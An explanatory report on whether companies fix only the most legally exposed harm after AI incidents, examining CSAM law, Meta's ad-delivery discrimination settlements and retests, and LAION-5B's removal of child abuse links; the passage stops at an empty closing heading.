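# How legal exposure shapes what gets fixed after AI incidents

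## The claim, the terms and how to test it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system harms someone, or nearly does. Public databases collect such events, mostly from press reports, and *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. After an incident, the company behind the system may apologise, change the product, pay compensation or do nothing, and a court or regulator may order it to act. Many incidents expose several harms at once, and the law treats these harms very differently. An image generator that undresses children in photographs will probably undress adults too, and a chatbot with loose safeguards may write racist abuse as readily as it gives dangerous advice about medicines.

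The claim is that after an AI incident, companies fix the harm that carries the greatest legal exposure and leave related harms largely as they were. For example, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. In January 2026, Musk announced that his platform X would block such images in places where the law prohibits them, as Landers, Cuevas and Craig reported for the American broadcaster PBS. The claim attributes this pattern of selective fixes to the law, but evidence of the pattern does not by itself show that the law causes it, since it could have another cause.

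### Terms

The *headline harm* is the harm that dominates the complaints, charges and coverage after an incident. *Legal salience* is how much legal exposure a harm creates, based on how clearly illegal it is, how heavy the penalty is and how likely enforcement is. An *adjacent harm* is a different harm that the same incident exposes and that comes from the same or a closely related system, rule or dataset. *Remediation scope* is the set of harms, people, products and places that a fix covers.

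The scope of a fix can be wider than the law demands. Allmendinger and colleagues mention a $650 million settlement of privacy claims against Meta in Illinois. In November 2021, eight months after a court approved the settlement, Meta switched off face recognition on Facebook everywhere, not only in Illinois. A fair test has to be able to detect such wider fixes.

The headline harm is often, but not always, the most legally salient one. When Google's Gemini chatbot generated images of racially diverse Nazis in 2024, it drew widespread ridicule but created almost no legal exposure, since a historically false picture breaks no law in most countries. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) recounts that Google still acknowledged the inaccuracies and promised a fix. Such cases are more useful to this inquiry than those where the two harms coincide, because a narrow fix is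 then equally consistent with pressure from the press and pressure from the law.

### Why child sexual abuse material ranks highest

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual images or videos of children, is illegal in most countries. United States federal law makes producing, distributing, receiving and possessing it separate offences, and the Department of Justice's *Citizen's Guide To U.S. Federal Law On Child Pornography* classes the images as contraband. Consent is no defence, because a child cannot give it, whereas most disputes over intimate images of adults depend on whether the person consented.

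A federal statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, also requires online providers that obtain actual knowledge of an apparent offence to report it as soon as reasonably possible to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In 2024, Congress raised the maximum fines for knowing and wilful failure to report. For a provider with at least 100 million monthly users, the maximum rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for an initial failure and from $300,000 to $1 million for later ones. The statute does not require providers to search for offences, so a well-publicised incident may change a company's legal position by giving it the knowledge that triggers the duty.

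Those fines are small for a large company. Allmendinger and colleagues list much higher maximum fines elsewhere. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine an online service up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and the European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Neither power is limited to CSAM. CSAM ranks at the top more because it is almost certainly illegal and can lead to criminal charges than because of the fine for a missed report.

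CSAM also has little protection as speech, though "little" needs some care since August 2026. That month, in the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a US federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of one charge against a man whom prosecutors accuse of generating obscene images of children with Stable Diffusion, an image model, on his own laptop. The full opinion, which Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces, sets out the Supreme Court precedents behind the result:

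- In 1969 the Court protected the possession of obscene material at home.
- In 1982 it placed CSAM outside the First Amendment, whether obscene or not, because the images record the abuse of a real child.
- In 1990 it let states punish possession of such images even at home.
- In 2002 it refused to extend that reasoning to images made without any real child.

The government conceded that Anderegg's images showed no actual child, so the judges held that he could not be tried for possessing them at home. The charges of producing the images, distributing them and transferring them to a minor remain. The 2002 decision left open the separate question of images that alter photographs of real children, but noted that they implicate those children's interests.

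Courts disagree on this point. The Department of Justice reports that another federal court, before the conviction of an Ohio man, Cody Prater, ruled that possessing and receiving obscene AI-generated images of child abuse is not protected speech. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, wants the Supreme Court to settle the matter. The exception gives companies almost no protection anyway, because it covers a private person at home rather than a firm whose product makes such images and delivers them to users.

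The harm in the top row of the table creates far more legal exposure than any other common AI harm. The ranking is rough, and below the top row it is a judgement about typical cases. The order can reverse in a particular country or for a particular victim.

| Harm | How certain is illegality? | Penalty | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSAM | Near certain in most countries | Prison; fines on providers that fail to report | Likely |
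| Intimate images of adults without consent | Varies by country, and often with whether someone shared the image | Criminal in some places, civil or none in others | Uneven |
| Racist text | Mostly lawful in the US; some incitement is a crime in parts of Europe | Ranges from none to criminal | Rare in the US |
| False medical advice | Often lawful in itself; liability usually needs an injured person who relied on it | Mostly damages | Case by case |

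In the lower rows, a company may have no legal reason to act. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages within a day of its launch in 2016. Richards and colleagues found that no regulation applied, and that Microsoft's only response was a blog post promising to improve the technology.

### The before-and-after test

The test has three steps. The first is to list the harms that the incident exposed, preferably before reading the company's announcement, because announcements tend to include their own list. The second is to record the remediation scope. The third is to measure how often each harm occurs before and after the fix, with the same prompts and rules for counting a failure. A measurement made after an announced fix is a *retest*.

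In an invented example, testers send a chatbot 100 prompts aimed at the headline harm and 100 aimed at an adjacent harm, both before and after a fix. The chatbot produces the headline harm 40 times before the fix and 2 times after it, a drop of 95%. The adjacent harm goes from 30 times to 28, a drop of about 7%. With samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce a drop from 30 to 28, because the 95% margin of error on that change is roughly 13 percentage points either way. The drop from 40 to 2 is far outside its own margin of about 10 points. These results suggest that the company fixed the headline harm but did not measurably change the adjacent one.

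Four results are possible. Every figure in the table is again invented. The last column tracks the headline harm in a second product of the same company.

| Result | Headline harm per 100 prompts | Adjacent harm per 100 prompts | Headline harm in the second product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both fixed | 40 → 2 | 30 → 3 | 5 → 5 |
| Headline only | 40 → 2 | 30 → 28 | 5 → 5 |
| Neither | 40 → 38 | 30 → 29 | 5 → 5 |
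| Harm moved elsewhere | 40 → 2 | 30 → 28 | 5 → 35 |

A tester who looked only at the original product would mistake the bottom row for "headline only". Harm can move to another product, website or country.

Data from real incidents is seldom this clean. Incidents are unexpected, so often nobody measured the rate beforehand. Companies also update their models for unrelated reasons, which may reduce an adjacent harm even if nobody intended to. If the incident concerns a written rule or a dataset, the test should count passages or files rather than answers to prompts.

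The test most needs data on CSAM, but testing models for it also carries legal risk. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Landers and colleagues that the law has no exception or defence for research or testing that involves illegal imagery. People who look for a model's weak points by trying to make it produce CSAM therefore risk prosecution. Tech Policy Press notes that some states, including Arkansas, have exempted this kind of testing, but a state exemption gives no protection from federal law. Outsiders can thus retest the adjacent harms fairly freely, but for CSAM, the most legally salient harm, they have to rely on the company's word or indirect evidence.

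### Rival explanations

Suppose the result is "headline only". Legal exposure is one explanation, and there are at least four others.

A company may have fixed the headline harm because it was the most severe. Legislators reserve the heaviest penalties for what they regard as the worst conduct, so severity and legal risk rise together and their effects are hard to separate. Cases are useful for testing the claim when an adjacent harm was about as severe as the headline harm but carried much less legal risk, because a company that ranks harms by severity should have fixed both.

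Ease of detection could produce the same pattern. Software can match a known illegal image against a list of digital fingerprints, but spotting false medical advice takes medical knowledge and some sense of who is asking. If ease of detection is the explanation, the harms left unfixed should be those that had no workable detector. The explanation fails wherever a company already had a suitable tool and did not apply it to a related harm.

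Some direct evidence that publicity affects what companies fix comes from facial analysis software. After public audits of how accurately their products guessed a person's gender, Microsoft and Amazon both released new versions. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested the two companies' products in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities, along with a product from Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered. They compared accuracy across four groups, darker- and lighter-skinned women and men. For gender, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, against 19.1 for Clarifai. For age, which the earlier audits had not examined, the gap was 29.5 points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may give companies a reason to fix only the task the auditors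 chose.

This looks very much like a headline-only fix, and the pressure came from published audits, not from a court order. It is not a full before-and-after test, however, because nobody had measured the age gaps before the audits. Age was also the harder task for every product, so part of the gap may reflect difficulty rather than neglect. In other cases, the best evidence for separating the effects of publicity and law is probably where the fix applies. Statutes mostly apply within one country, while news spreads between countries, so a fix that applies only in countries with a prohibition suggests that the law prompted it.

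Finally, the company may have looked at the adjacent content, found it lawful, and chosen to allow it as a matter of free expression. This explanation is similar to the claim, since legality matters in both, but here the company left the harm in place by deliberate decision rather than for lack of legal pressure. A policy written before the incident would support this explanation much more than a justification that appears only after journalists ask about the remaining harm.

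Only publicity comes with retest numbers of this kind. Severity, detection and deliberate permission are hypotheses to hold against the cases.

### Evidence across many incidents

No study that tests the claim across many incidents has come to light. Several come near it.

Allmendinger and colleagues come closest. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers checked whether companies had disclosed the type of risk behind each of 1,901 incidents, either beforehand or in the next filing. Companies had done so for 67% of system failures, such as malfunctions and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The difference also appears within individual companies. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the risk type before the incident for 66% of its system failures and none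 of its social harms. Online fraud is the most suggestive category. Companies never disclosed the risk type in 42% of fraud incidents, which the researchers attribute partly to platforms' legal protection from liability for content posted by others.

These findings fit the idea that companies focus on harms that expose them legally and financially. But a company can disclose a risk in a filing without fixing the problem, and the researchers observed only disclosures, not what each harm cost the company.

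Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, classified the aftermath of 1,060 incidents. The organisation responsible made some statement in 51% of them. Any form of remedy appeared in 15%, compensation in 6%, and the withdrawal of a product or feature in 4%. So "neither" is possible in any given case, and probably common, although press reports would miss private fixes. Xiao and colleagues did not compare what happened to different harms within one incident. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, started from 9,705 database entries and sorted the reported responses into 32 types. They state that their scheme does not record whether a response reduced harm or was even carried out.

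Richards and colleagues provide some evidence on legal pressure from seven incidents in which a company's own system had harmed its users and the database recorded a response. In three of them, the authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data law. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial, ranging from a bare acknowledgement to temporarily disabling a feature. Seven incidents are weak evidence, and the comparison is between incidents rather than between harms within the same incident.

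A larger study would first need better incident records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that databases and regulators define incidents differently, with some including events that could have caused harm and others requiring that harm actually occurred. It also lists as an open question whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest, hosts several classification schemes, some based on cause and others on harm, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Until someone records each harm within an incident separately and measures it after the fix, the comparison has to proceed case by case.

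## Facebook's advertising system: a remedy limited to housing, jobs and credit

Facebook's advertising system is a good first case because outsiders can test it. Anyone can buy an ad, and the platform reports roughly who saw it. Researchers have done this after each of two legal settlements changed the system. The company renamed itself Meta in 2021, between the two settlements.

The main harm was discrimination in ads for housing, jobs and credit, which US federal law forbids. But Facebook's own software can also produce a lopsided audience even when the advertiser wants a mixed one, and it can do this for ads outside those three categories, such as ads for colleges.

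### Targeting and delivery

An ad reaches people in two steps. In the first, targeting, the advertiser chooses who is eligible to see the ad, for example by location, interests or a list of existing customers. In the second, delivery, the platform decides which of those eligible people actually see it. Whenever a user's screen has room for an ad, the platform runs an auction among the ads whose audience includes that user. The ads compete on a total value, for which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give this formula:

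total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Meta's software estimates that rate and the quality score, and usually sets the bid too, within the advertiser's budget.

Advertisers can discriminate through targeting. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Discrimination can also occur in delivery, where it is harder to see and the employer may never find out about it. If the software has learned that women click on ads for supermarket jobs more often than men do, it gives the ad a higher value in auctions for women, so the ad wins more of those auctions.

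Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to measure this second step, delivery. They ran ads at the same time, with the same target audience and bidding strategy, and changed only each ad's content and the page it linked to. Competition from other advertisers affected every ad equally, so differences in who saw them had to come from delivery. Facebook reports viewers' gender but not their race, so the researchers uploaded lists from public voter records in which the Black and white voters lived in different areas, and inferred viewers' race from Facebook's reports of where they were.

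The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, with five images for each. At the extremes, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Some housing ads reached an audience that was 51% Black, while others reached one that was over 72% Black. Budget also affected who saw an ad, with the same ad reaching an audience that was over 55% male on a very low budget and under 45% male on a high one.

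The skew did not depend on how viewers reacted to the ads. In another experiment, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female images 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When they targeted all US users, the audience was still about 60% men for the invisible male images and about 45% men for the invisible female ones, much like the visible versions. Facebook's software was apparently classifying the images itself. The researchers ran all of these ads themselves, so the figures do not measure how skewed job or housing ads are in general, and they describe the skew only as potentially illegal.

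### The 2019 settlement

In March 2019, Facebook settled five legal actions that civil rights groups, a trade union, workers and consumers had brought since 2016. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented some of them. The two sides' joint statement, the ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), shows that the plaintiffs were mainly concerned with targeting. Facebook agreed to send all housing, employment and credit ads through a separate portal with these restrictions:

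- Advertisers could not target by age, gender or zip code.
- Any area they chose had to extend at least 15 miles from an address or a city centre.
- They could not use targeting options that described a legally protected group or appeared to relate to one.
- The "Lookalike Audience" tool, which finds users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, had to ignore age, gender, zip code and several other details.

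The settlement's detailed terms, in the ACLU's *Exhibit A Programmatic Relief*, define each category of ad by federal statute. A housing ad is one that the Fair Housing Act covers, a credit ad is one that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers, and an employment ad is one that either of two employment discrimination laws covers. For ads in these categories, the terms protect a much wider list of characteristics than the statutes do, including political affiliation, personal appearance and lawful source of income, some of which only state or local laws protect.

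Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, explained the choice of categories in *Doing More to Protect Against Discrimination in Housing, Employment and Credit Advertising* (2019) by pointing to a "long history of discrimination" in those three areas. In an earlier letter, reported by The Forward, she had defended marketing based on race and culture in general as common and legitimate. The ACLU also wanted special treatment for the same three kinds of ad, citing "applicable civil rights laws". The two reasons are hard to separate, since the laws were a response to that history.

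In one respect, Facebook promised more than the settlement required. The settlement called for a tool that let anyone search current housing ads, including ads aimed at other people. In *A Second Update on Our Civil Rights Audit* (2019), Facebook committed to making employment and credit ads searchable too.

The settlement did very little about delivery. Facebook agreed to have outside experts study possible bias in its algorithms and to consider any recommendations. A few weeks later, Ali and colleagues warned that limits on targeting could not fix delivery and might make it matter more, because advertisers who cannot narrow their audience leave more of the choice of who sees an ad to the platform.

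### Special Ad Audiences

Facebook renamed the restricted version of the Lookalike tool "Special Ad Audiences". In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested whether removing age, gender and the other details had removed the bias. They gave both tools the same deliberately lopsided lists of 10,000 voters and compared the resulting audiences.

The difference between the two tools was small. When the source list was all women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad with the ordinary tool and 91.2% with the restricted one. When the list was all men, men made up over 99% and over 95%, respectively. Age followed the same pattern.

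Race was harder to measure, so the researchers checked how many members of two large groups of North Carolina voters, one Black and one white, were in each new audience. Starting from a list of Black voters, the restricted tool included 62.3% of the Black group and 12.3% of the white group, while the ordinary tool included 61.0% and 16.0%. The researchers call this result only suggestive because they did not know the race of most people in the new audiences.

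They also simulated an employer looking for people similar to its current staff, using Facebook as the employer. The restricted tool produced an audience that was 88% male, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers.

The tool's output could reflect gender even without gender as an input, because other information about a user, such as the pages they visit, correlates with gender. Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. The company had removed the inputs that the settlement named, but the bias in the output mostly remained.

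### The 2022 settlement and the Variance Reduction System

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with housing discrimination on 28 March 2019, days after the civil rights settlement, and this time the allegations included delivery. The case passed to the Justice Department, which sued and settled on the same day in June 2022. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and build a system to correct skewed delivery. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, which was the legal maximum, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case, but a trivial sum for Meta. The requirement to change the product was a greater burden, but it covered only housing ads because the government had sued under the Fair Housing Act.

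The new system, the Variance Reduction System, compares the people who could have seen an ad with the people who did see it. It works as follows:

1. The advertiser declares that the ad is for housing. Meta also checks ads itself and refuses to run housing ads that advertisers have not declared.
2. Meta identifies the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. People who saw more ads in that period count for more. Each group's share of this weighted total is its *eligible ratio*.
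3. While the ad runs, Meta measures each group's share of the ad's impressions, meaning the number of times the ad appears on someone's screen. This share is the *delivery ratio*.
4. The system calculates the gap between the two, which the settlement calls *variance*.
5. Software then raises or lowers the bids that Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf, so that the ad wins more auctions for a group that has seen too little of it or fewer for a group that has seen too much. The measuring and adjusting continue while the ad runs.

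The variance is half the sum of the differences across all groups:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience but the ad goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to close the gap. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and zip code. The software that adjusts the bids uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurement, and does not receive any individual's race or gender.

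In January 2023, the two sides agreed on targets, each of which is the minimum percentage of housing ads that must stay within a given variance. The full set, as Imana and colleagues list it, is:

| Size of ad | Gender variance up to 5% | Gender variance up to 10% | Race variance up to 5% | Race variance up to 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 300 impressions | 78.3% | 90.2% | 56.8% | 80.1% |
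| At least 1,000 impressions | 84.5% | 91.7% | 61.0% | 81.0% |

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance every four months. Meta paid for the reviews and supplied the data. Imana and colleagues note that the firm ran no test ads and had no access to Meta's internal data, so it could check Meta's calculations more easily than the data behind them.

Meta could also meet the targets without helping many people. The targets count impressions rather than people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has no gender variance. They also count every ad equally, however many impressions it gets. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers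 present this as a weakness in the terms and have no evidence that Meta exploits it.

### What the retest found

Imana and colleagues also tested the system on live ads. Advertisers have to declare housing ads, which switches the system on, so the researchers could not run real housing ads without it. They used six other ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They ran each ad both undeclared, with the system off, and falsely declared as housing, with the system on. With three audiences for each ad, this gave 18 comparisons for race and 18 for gender.

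The system reduced race variance, which was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without it and below 10% in all 18 with it. Gender variance was already mostly below 5%, so the system had little to correct. The researchers could not see the true eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the system on, which makes those ads look closer to the baseline than they may have been.

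Meta had meanwhile extended the system to employment and credit ads, which the 2022 settlement did not require. The researchers tested the extension with the hair product ad, which they expected Facebook to show mostly to Black women, by declaring it in turn as a housing, employment and credit ad. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience when the ad had no label and 43–44% when it was labeled as housing, close to their estimated 42% share of the eligible audience. The employment and credit labels reduced the share only to 55–60%, and the variance stayed above the 10% limit that applies to most housing ads.

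These shares do not depend much on the estimated baseline. Using the midpoints, the housing label moved the audience by about 19 percentage points and the other two labels by about 5. The test used a single ad and three audiences, so it needs repeating with more ads. But the ad was the same each time, and its legal category was the main thing that changed.

The correction also had drawbacks for advertisers and users. Across the 36 comparisons, ads with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost 12% more. Both groups often saw less of the hair product ad, so part of the gain in equality came from showing it to fewer people. This loss of reach was avoidable. When the researchers split an ad's budget equally between Black women, Black men, white women and white men, the ad reached more people in every group than it did under Meta's system.

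### Ads for colleges

The remedy does not cover education, where biased ad delivery could also do serious harm. Students at American for-profit colleges default on their loans more often and earn less afterwards than comparable students elsewhere. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at these colleges, compared with 14% at public ones. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) asked whether Meta's software was reinforcing this pattern.

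They chose three pairs of colleges, each with one for-profit and one public college. All six offered online degrees and were fairly easy to get into. Between April 2023 and April 2024, they ran ads for both colleges in each pair at the same time, to audiences of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters. The ads had similar wording and showed no faces. They then repeated the test with the Black and white voters' locations swapped, in case geography explained the result.

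In all six runs, Black users made up a larger share of the for-profit college's audience than of the public college's. The difference was statistically significant in five of them. It grew when the researchers used images from the colleges' real advertising, which more often showed Black faces at the for-profit colleges and white faces at the public ones. For Strayer University and Colorado State University, the difference rose from 7 to 11 percentage points.

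In another test, they advertised three colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The ad for one of them, DeVry University, reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for the public college's ad. The skew was significant for two of the three colleges.

This shows that skewed delivery continued in education after Meta had begun correcting it for housing, although it was not a full before-and-after test because nobody had measured college ads before Meta changed its system. Two of the six ads in the 2025 retest were for universities. When the researchers declared those ads as housing, their race variance fell below 10%, like that of the others. Meta's tool could therefore correct college ads, but Meta did not apply it to them.

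The study soon led to a lawsuit. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta in the District of Columbia's Superior Court. *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta disproportionately steers for-profit colleges' ads to Black users and public colleges' ads to white users. MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Discriminatory College Ads* traces these allegations to the 2024 study. The case relies on the District's human rights and consumer protection laws. Federal law also prohibits racial discrimination in education, but Meta is not a school, and the rule that Imana and colleagues cite applies to schools that receive federal funding.

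Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on the ground that it was protected by Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for content that other people post. Judge Yvonne Williams rejected all of Meta's arguments in July 2025, according to the Equal Rights Center's *Behind the Scenes*. The case could continue, but she did not find that Meta had discriminated. No later ruling is known.

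### After June 2026

In a letter on behalf of both sides, the U.S. government told the court that the 2022 settlement's fixed term would end on 27 June 2026. There is no known account of whether Meta kept, changed or switched off the Variance Reduction System after that date.

The settlement bound Meta only while it lasted. The government permanently gave up its claims from before the settlement, but its promise not to bring a new case over the same allegations lasted only as long as the settlement. The Fair Housing Act still applies, so Meta still has some legal exposure, though less than it had with the targets in place. Researchers could check whether the system still works by repeating the paired-ad test, which cost them $20 an ad. If Meta has kept the system at full strength without court supervision, that would be good evidence against the claim that companies fix only what the law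 makes them fix.

### Which explanations fit

The law shaped this remedy. The 2019 settlement defined its categories by statute, and the 2022 settlement covered only housing ads, the kind the government had sued over. In the one available comparison, the correction was much stronger for housing ads. Illegality alone does not explain this, because federal law also forbids discrimination in employment and credit ads. But for housing ads, Meta had numerical targets to meet and a court that could enforce them. This suggests that the likelihood of enforcement matters more than whether a harm is illegal.

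Publicity is a weaker explanation. Job ads produced some of the most striking results in the 2019 audit and were the subject of several of the original lawsuits, yet the later correction for them was weak. Publicity may still explain why Meta extended the system to jobs and credit. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta also planned to add insurance and financial products from January 2025. These voluntary extensions count against a strict version of the claim, although they are weaker evidence if the system barely works in those areas.

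Severity does not explain the limit well either, since missing out on a job is not obviously less serious than missing out on a flat. A better explanation is that Meta deliberately permitted such targeting elsewhere. Sandberg had defended marketing by race and culture before the 2019 settlement, so Meta did not invent that position afterwards. But she was defending advertisers' choices about whom to target, which does not justify software that skews an audience without the advertiser's knowledge.

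Cost is another possible explanation. The system makes ads 12% more expensive per person reached, which gives Meta a commercial reason to use it sparingly. The two explanations are compatible, because a company has most reason to stop at the legal minimum when going further would cost it money.

The tool worked on college ads, so ease of detection does not explain why they went uncorrected. But it may explain why the Variance Reduction System measures only sex and estimated race or ethnicity, when the Fair Housing Act protects seven characteristics: race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. Meta could take sex from profiles and estimate race from names and addresses, but religion and disability are much harder to infer, and trying to infer them would raise privacy problems. Even for housing ads, the remedy was therefore narrower than the law behind it. The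 system does not measure age either, although one of the employment laws named in the 2019 settlement is specifically about age discrimination. Meta appears to have reused for job ads a system designed around housing law.

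## LAION-5B: removing links to child abuse images from a training dataset

LAION-5B was a public list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each paired with a caption. LAION, a German nonprofit that makes open datasets for AI research, released it in 2022, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. In December 2023, researchers reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset and eight months later published a version with such links removed. Unlike Meta, which acted under a settlement, LAION acted in response to a research report.

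LAION took the links from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web, along with the text that websites attach to images for people who cannot see them. Software discarded entries whose text did not match the image. Each remaining entry held a link, the text and automatic estimates, including *p_unsafe*, the estimated probability that the image was sexual or otherwise "not safe for work". The dataset contained no images, so anyone who wanted to train a model on them had to download them from the original websites, and would then hold copies of any illegal ones.

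### What the Stanford report found

The report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), came from the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research institute that studies the misuse of technology. Thiel described his methods in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). He started with the entries that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be unsafe and sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known CSAM. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is legally allowed to view such images, checked the matches. Thiel then searched the dataset for entries similar to the confirmed ones and ran further images through a classifier designed to detect new CSAM.

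This produced 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organizations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). Thiel thought this was a significant undercount. About 30% of the links he checked were already dead, and his "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what he had found.

In the report, Thiel also mentioned intimate images "published and gathered non-consensually", whose legality he described as "more variable by jurisdiction". He wrote that anyone who had downloaded the dataset had thousands of illegal images, even without counting these. He told Hendrix that he considers the intimate images "its own problem" and that most people in nude selfies probably never wanted them distributed, but he didn't give a count. The AI Incident Database filed the incident under the title "Child Sexual Abuse Material Taints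 Image Generators", which mentions only the child abuse images.

### The repair

LAION (2024) published a detailed log of the repair, which had four steps:

1. **Withdrawal.** On 19 December 2023, LAION took down the dataset and everything it knew to be derived from it, and urged users to delete or clean their copies. In a statement that day, LAION (2023) declared "zero tolerance" for illegal content. It added, after a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required the immediate deletion of CSAM.
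2. **Collecting hash lists.** A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file. The Canadian centre supplied 14 million hashes of known or suspected CSAM, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection body, supplied 2.2 million. Thiel supplied another 3,114.
3. **Matching.** LAION had computed a hash for every image in early 2023, to stop anyone from slipping false images into the dataset. It could therefore compare the lists without opening a single link. The Canadian list produced 1,129 matches, the British one 18 and Thiel's 1,714. The lists overlapped, so the number of links LAION removed was 2,236, including the 1,008 in the Stanford report.
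4. **Removing probable sexual content.** LAION then made two versions with different thresholds and released both in August 2024.

| Version | What LAION removed besides the matched links | Entries removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-LAION-5B research | Entries with *p_unsafe* above 0.95 and suspicious words in the text | 65 million (1.1%) |
| Re-LAION-5B research-safe | Also all entries with *p_unsafe* above 0.45 | 176 million (3.0%) |

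Thiel had warned that if LAION deleted only the CSAM links, anyone could compare the old and new versions and obtain a list of them. The large removals also addressed this risk by hiding the 2,236 links among tens of millions of harmless ones. The 0.95 threshold was aimed at CSAM too, since the overwhelming majority of the matches had scored above 0.99. LAION chose the 0.45 threshold to remove most sexual content of any kind, so only the research-safe version clearly addresses more than CSAM.

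### Why a hash list finds only known images

LAION matched *exact* hashes, which only identify identical files. Changing even one pixel produces a completely different hash. A *perceptual* hash, such as PhotoDNA's, describes what the image looks like, so it can also match resized or compressed copies.

An exact hash finds only identical copies of a listed image. A perceptual hash should also find resized copies. Neither can find a new photograph of abuse until somebody discovers it, judges it illegal and adds it to the list.

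LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound, because many of the links are probably dead, and cites it to refute claims of many thousands. But it is an upper bound only for images that LAION's partners already knew in July 2024, and exact matching would have missed altered copies of those. It does not contradict Thiel's guess, which included unlisted images. The removals by score probably also caught some unlisted CSAM, but nobody has reported how much, and there is no known outside retest of the repaired dataset for CSAM.

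### Fixes beyond CSAM

LAION also removed ordinary photographs of children. In June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 photos of Brazilian children in the dataset, including photos of births, birthday parties and school events. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 photos, of Australian children. One caption gave the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool. Each investigation covered less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than about 5,850 entries.

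Human Rights Watch gave LAION a list of 399 links. LAION confirmed private information in only some of them, but removed every link that matched the list. Human Rights Watch later confirmed that the photos were gone from the new dataset.

This counts against the claim that only legal exposure produces a fix, since LAION noted that the photos contained nothing illegal. The photos did create some legal risk, because LAION is based in Germany and the GDPR protects personal data even when it is publicly accessible (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, 2025). Australian law was weaker. In July 2026, Human Rights Watch was still asking for an explicit ban on scraping children's photos to train AI (*Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse*, 2026).

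The closest thing to a retest of the research-safe version is *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), which assembled a new dataset from nine sources. It kept only the LAION images that were also in the safe version, which removed 1.29 million. Three detectors then removed another 1.19 million images, about 1% of the combined pool. Some of those came from other sources, and the researchers deleted an image if any one detector flagged it, so the share that LAION had missed is unknown.

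### What remained

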